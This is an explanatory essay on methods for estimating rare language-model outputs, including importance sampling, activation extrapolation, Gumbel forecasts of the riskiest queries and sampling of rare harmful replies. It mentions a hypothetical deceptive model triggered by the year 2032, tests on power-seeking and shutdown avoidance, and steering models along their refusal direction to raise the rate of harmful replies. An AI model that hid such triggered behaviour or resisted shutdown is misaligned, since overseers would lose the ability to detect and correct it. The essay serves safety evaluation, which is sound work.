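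The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. In that many runs, plain sampling would miss even the most common target tokens about half the time and would almost always miss the rest. Wu and Hilton therefore treated the best single guess for all tokens as the equivalent of plain sampling. Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat this baseline, and importance sampling did best.

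Nothing about these outputs is harmful. They are just unlikely tokens, which makes them a convenient test case with known answers.

### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution $q$ that makes the target output more common, then corrects for the alteration. If $p$ is the original distribution,

$$P(\text{target}) = E_q\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{target}\}\right]$$

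where the last factor is 1 if input $x$ produces the target and 0 if not.

One of Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods changes the odds slightly at every position of the input. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token $w$ at position $i$ would raise the target's logit, and makes the helpful tokens more likely:

$$q_i(w) \propto p_i(w)\, e^{s_i(w)/T}$$

Here $s_i(w)$ is the estimated effect and $T$ controls how strongly the odds change. This is the exponential tilting that describes light-tailed sums, applied to input tokens instead of a model's components.

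Suppose an input has ten tokens, each of which is "b" 10% of the time, and the model produces the target only when all ten are "b". The probability of the target is then 1 in 10 billion. If $s_i/T$ is 2 for "b" and 0 for everything else, "b" comes up 45% of the time at each position, and about 1 input in 2,900 produces the target. Each input that does counts as 0.00000029 of a success, so the average is still 1 in 10 billion.

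The other importance-sampling method takes a random walk through possible inputs by changing tokens, and spends more time on inputs that give the target a high logit. It can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination, which separate changes at each position can't represent.

Activation extrapolation doesn't have to find an input that produces the target. The simpler version measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit on ordinary inputs, fits a normal distribution to it, and calculates how often the gap would close. The other version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the model's final activations, rescaled so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. It splits each activation into a part $a$ along one direction chosen for the target token and a remainder $b$, then combines the parts from different inputs:

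$$u_{ij} = a_i + b_j$$

The 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion combinations. These are realistic only if the two parts are independent, and QLD also works best if both parts contribute about equally to the rare output. Suppose the target appears when $a$ and $b$ both take values that occur once in 10,000 inputs. The sample would contain six or seven of each, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the target, which gives the correct probability of 1 in 100 million. But if the target depended only on $a$ taking a value that occurs once in 100 million inputs, the sample would almost certainly not contain that value, and recombining the parts couldn't create it.

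QLD singles out one direction, but it is poorly suited to a single large jump along it. It works better when the component along that direction and the remainder are both moderately unusual.

### What the comparison implies

The success of importance sampling doesn't show that rare outputs come from many small shifts inside the model. Slightly unusual tokens at every position could still drive one attention head to an extreme value. QLD's weaker results don't rule out a single dominant direction either, since QLD can fail when the two parts are dependent or contribute unevenly. The test inputs also suited the position-by-position method, because their tokens were independent, unlike those in ordinary text.

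The ranking may depend on how the researchers scored the estimates. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which can turn an estimate of zero into a positive number. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reused the benchmark with a score that doesn't need this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. They attribute this overestimation mainly to the assumption of independence.

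Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare output in stages. Their method draws activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those in which the target token comes closest to being the model's output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one activation in ten passes at each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 1 in 100 million. The method was often more accurate than QLD when the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but QLD did better when underestimates were penalized heavily.

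The fitted distribution worked better when its tails were heavier than a normal distribution's. In matched tests, the normal version's loss was typically about five times higher. This result doesn't establish a single big jump, because a shared factor that scales every coordinate at once can also produce heavy tails. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the extreme activations the method generates may not correspond to any real text.

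In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than methods that treat it as a black box. His example was a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary test inputs would be unlikely to trigger the change.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studied much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows a particular behavior. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually look safe if a tester samples one reply, but it is much riskier than a query at one in a billion.

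For their misuse tests, the researchers had another model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because they could compute either without generating a reply. The probability of a specific answer doesn't account for replies that give the same information in different words, so in a smaller experiment they sampled hundreds of replies per query and counted those that contained the key word.

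The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

According to extreme-value theory, the largest of many random values tends toward one of three standard distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution. For high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line:

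$$\ln P(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation and extend it. They forecast the score of the riskiest of $n$ queries by finding the score that a fraction $1/n$ of queries should exceed. In this made-up example, the score rises by about 0.41 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest one |
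|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

In the misuse tests, the researchers used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The Gumbel forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The researchers report that 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of 10. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method's. A low forecast could make an unsafe model look safe.

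Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given risk were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.7 for the simpler method. The forecasts also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers may not reflect what it would do in practice.

The evaluation and deployment queries in all these tests came from the same source, so the forecasts may no longer apply if users start asking different kinds of questions. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations, and the researchers didn't check forecasts for billions of queries.

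Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was very risky. The chance of at least one harmful reply to $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply is 63%. The overall chance is the same if one query has a 63% chance and the rest are safe. Risk can be spread across many queries or concentrated in a few, just as a behavior can depend on many of a model's components or only a few.

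### An extreme input is not an extreme component

A query can be far riskier than others even if no component of the model takes an extreme value. Suppose the logit for "Sorry" is usually 13.8 higher than the logit for "Sure", 50 components contribute equally to this difference, and each contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across queries. If the reply is harmful whenever it opens with "Sure", a typical query has about a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. The table shows three unusual queries.

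| Change from the usual contributions | Lead for "Sorry" | Risk of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All 50 components fall by 0.14 | 6.8 | 1 in 900 |
| One component falls by 7 | 6.8 | 1 in 900 |
| One component falls by 7 and another rises by 7 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

When all 50 components fall by 0.14, the query is about 1,100 times riskier than usual, even though each component is only 0.7 standard deviations below its average. The query is no riskier than usual if one component falls by 7 and another rises by 7, which puts both 35 standard deviations from their averages. The two queries with a risk of 1 in 900 have the same elicitation probability because their final lead is the same.

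As in the earlier example with 100 normal terms, the 50 small shifts would be much less unusual if they had a common cause. If every pair of components has a correlation of 0.1, the total falls by at least 7 on about 1 query in 50, compared with 1 in 2.7 million if the components are independent.

The Gumbel fit doesn't show whether a query's score becomes large through many small shifts or a single big jump, even if the score were a simple sum of component contributions. Sums of independent normal terms become large in the first way and sums of independent lognormal terms in the second, but the largest values of both normal and lognormal variables tend toward a Gumbel distribution as the sample grows.

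### Rare harmful replies to a fixed query

A model can also give a harmful reply to a query it almost always refuses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled five chat models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the queries when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74.0% of the queries produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

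Another model judged whether each reply was harmful, and its mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of queries that produced only safe replies would appear to have produced a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made such mistakes considerably less often, at least on that model's replies.

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the replies. They steered each model along its refusal direction to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the steered model. If the steered model was 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a reply, that reply counted as one-thousandth of a sample. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to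 20 times fewer samples.

This works because the steered model writes harmful replies that the original model could also have written. The weights depend only on the text's probability, so the method would work even if the original model's projection on the refusal direction were normal when it wrote such a reply by chance.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimated risk. The researchers had another model rephrase each query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest version raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. An unusually risky input can therefore look much like an ordinary one. Comparing the model's activations on the original and riskiest versions could show whether one component had changed a lot or many had changed a little.

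*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many replies in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to become harmful. The model's activations are one possible signal for this grouping. The method then copies replies in the small groups that seem more likely to become harmful and drops some from the large, ordinary groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

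For example, suppose 2 of 100 unfinished replies look more likely to turn harmful than the rest. The method might continue 50 copies of these 2, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 copies of the others, each with a weight of 0.0196. If 5 of the first 50 turn out harmful and none of the others do, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 1 in 500. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the replies are grouped. Activations that predict harm make the method more efficient, even if they don't cause the harm.

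None of these studies was designed to compare individual components in rare harmful replies with the same components in ordinary ones, but their methods could make such a comparison practical. A researcher could use importance sampling to collect harmful replies, run them through the original model without steering, and record the activations at each token. The tokens just before a reply turns harmful would be the most informative, because later activations also respond to the harmful text the model has already written.
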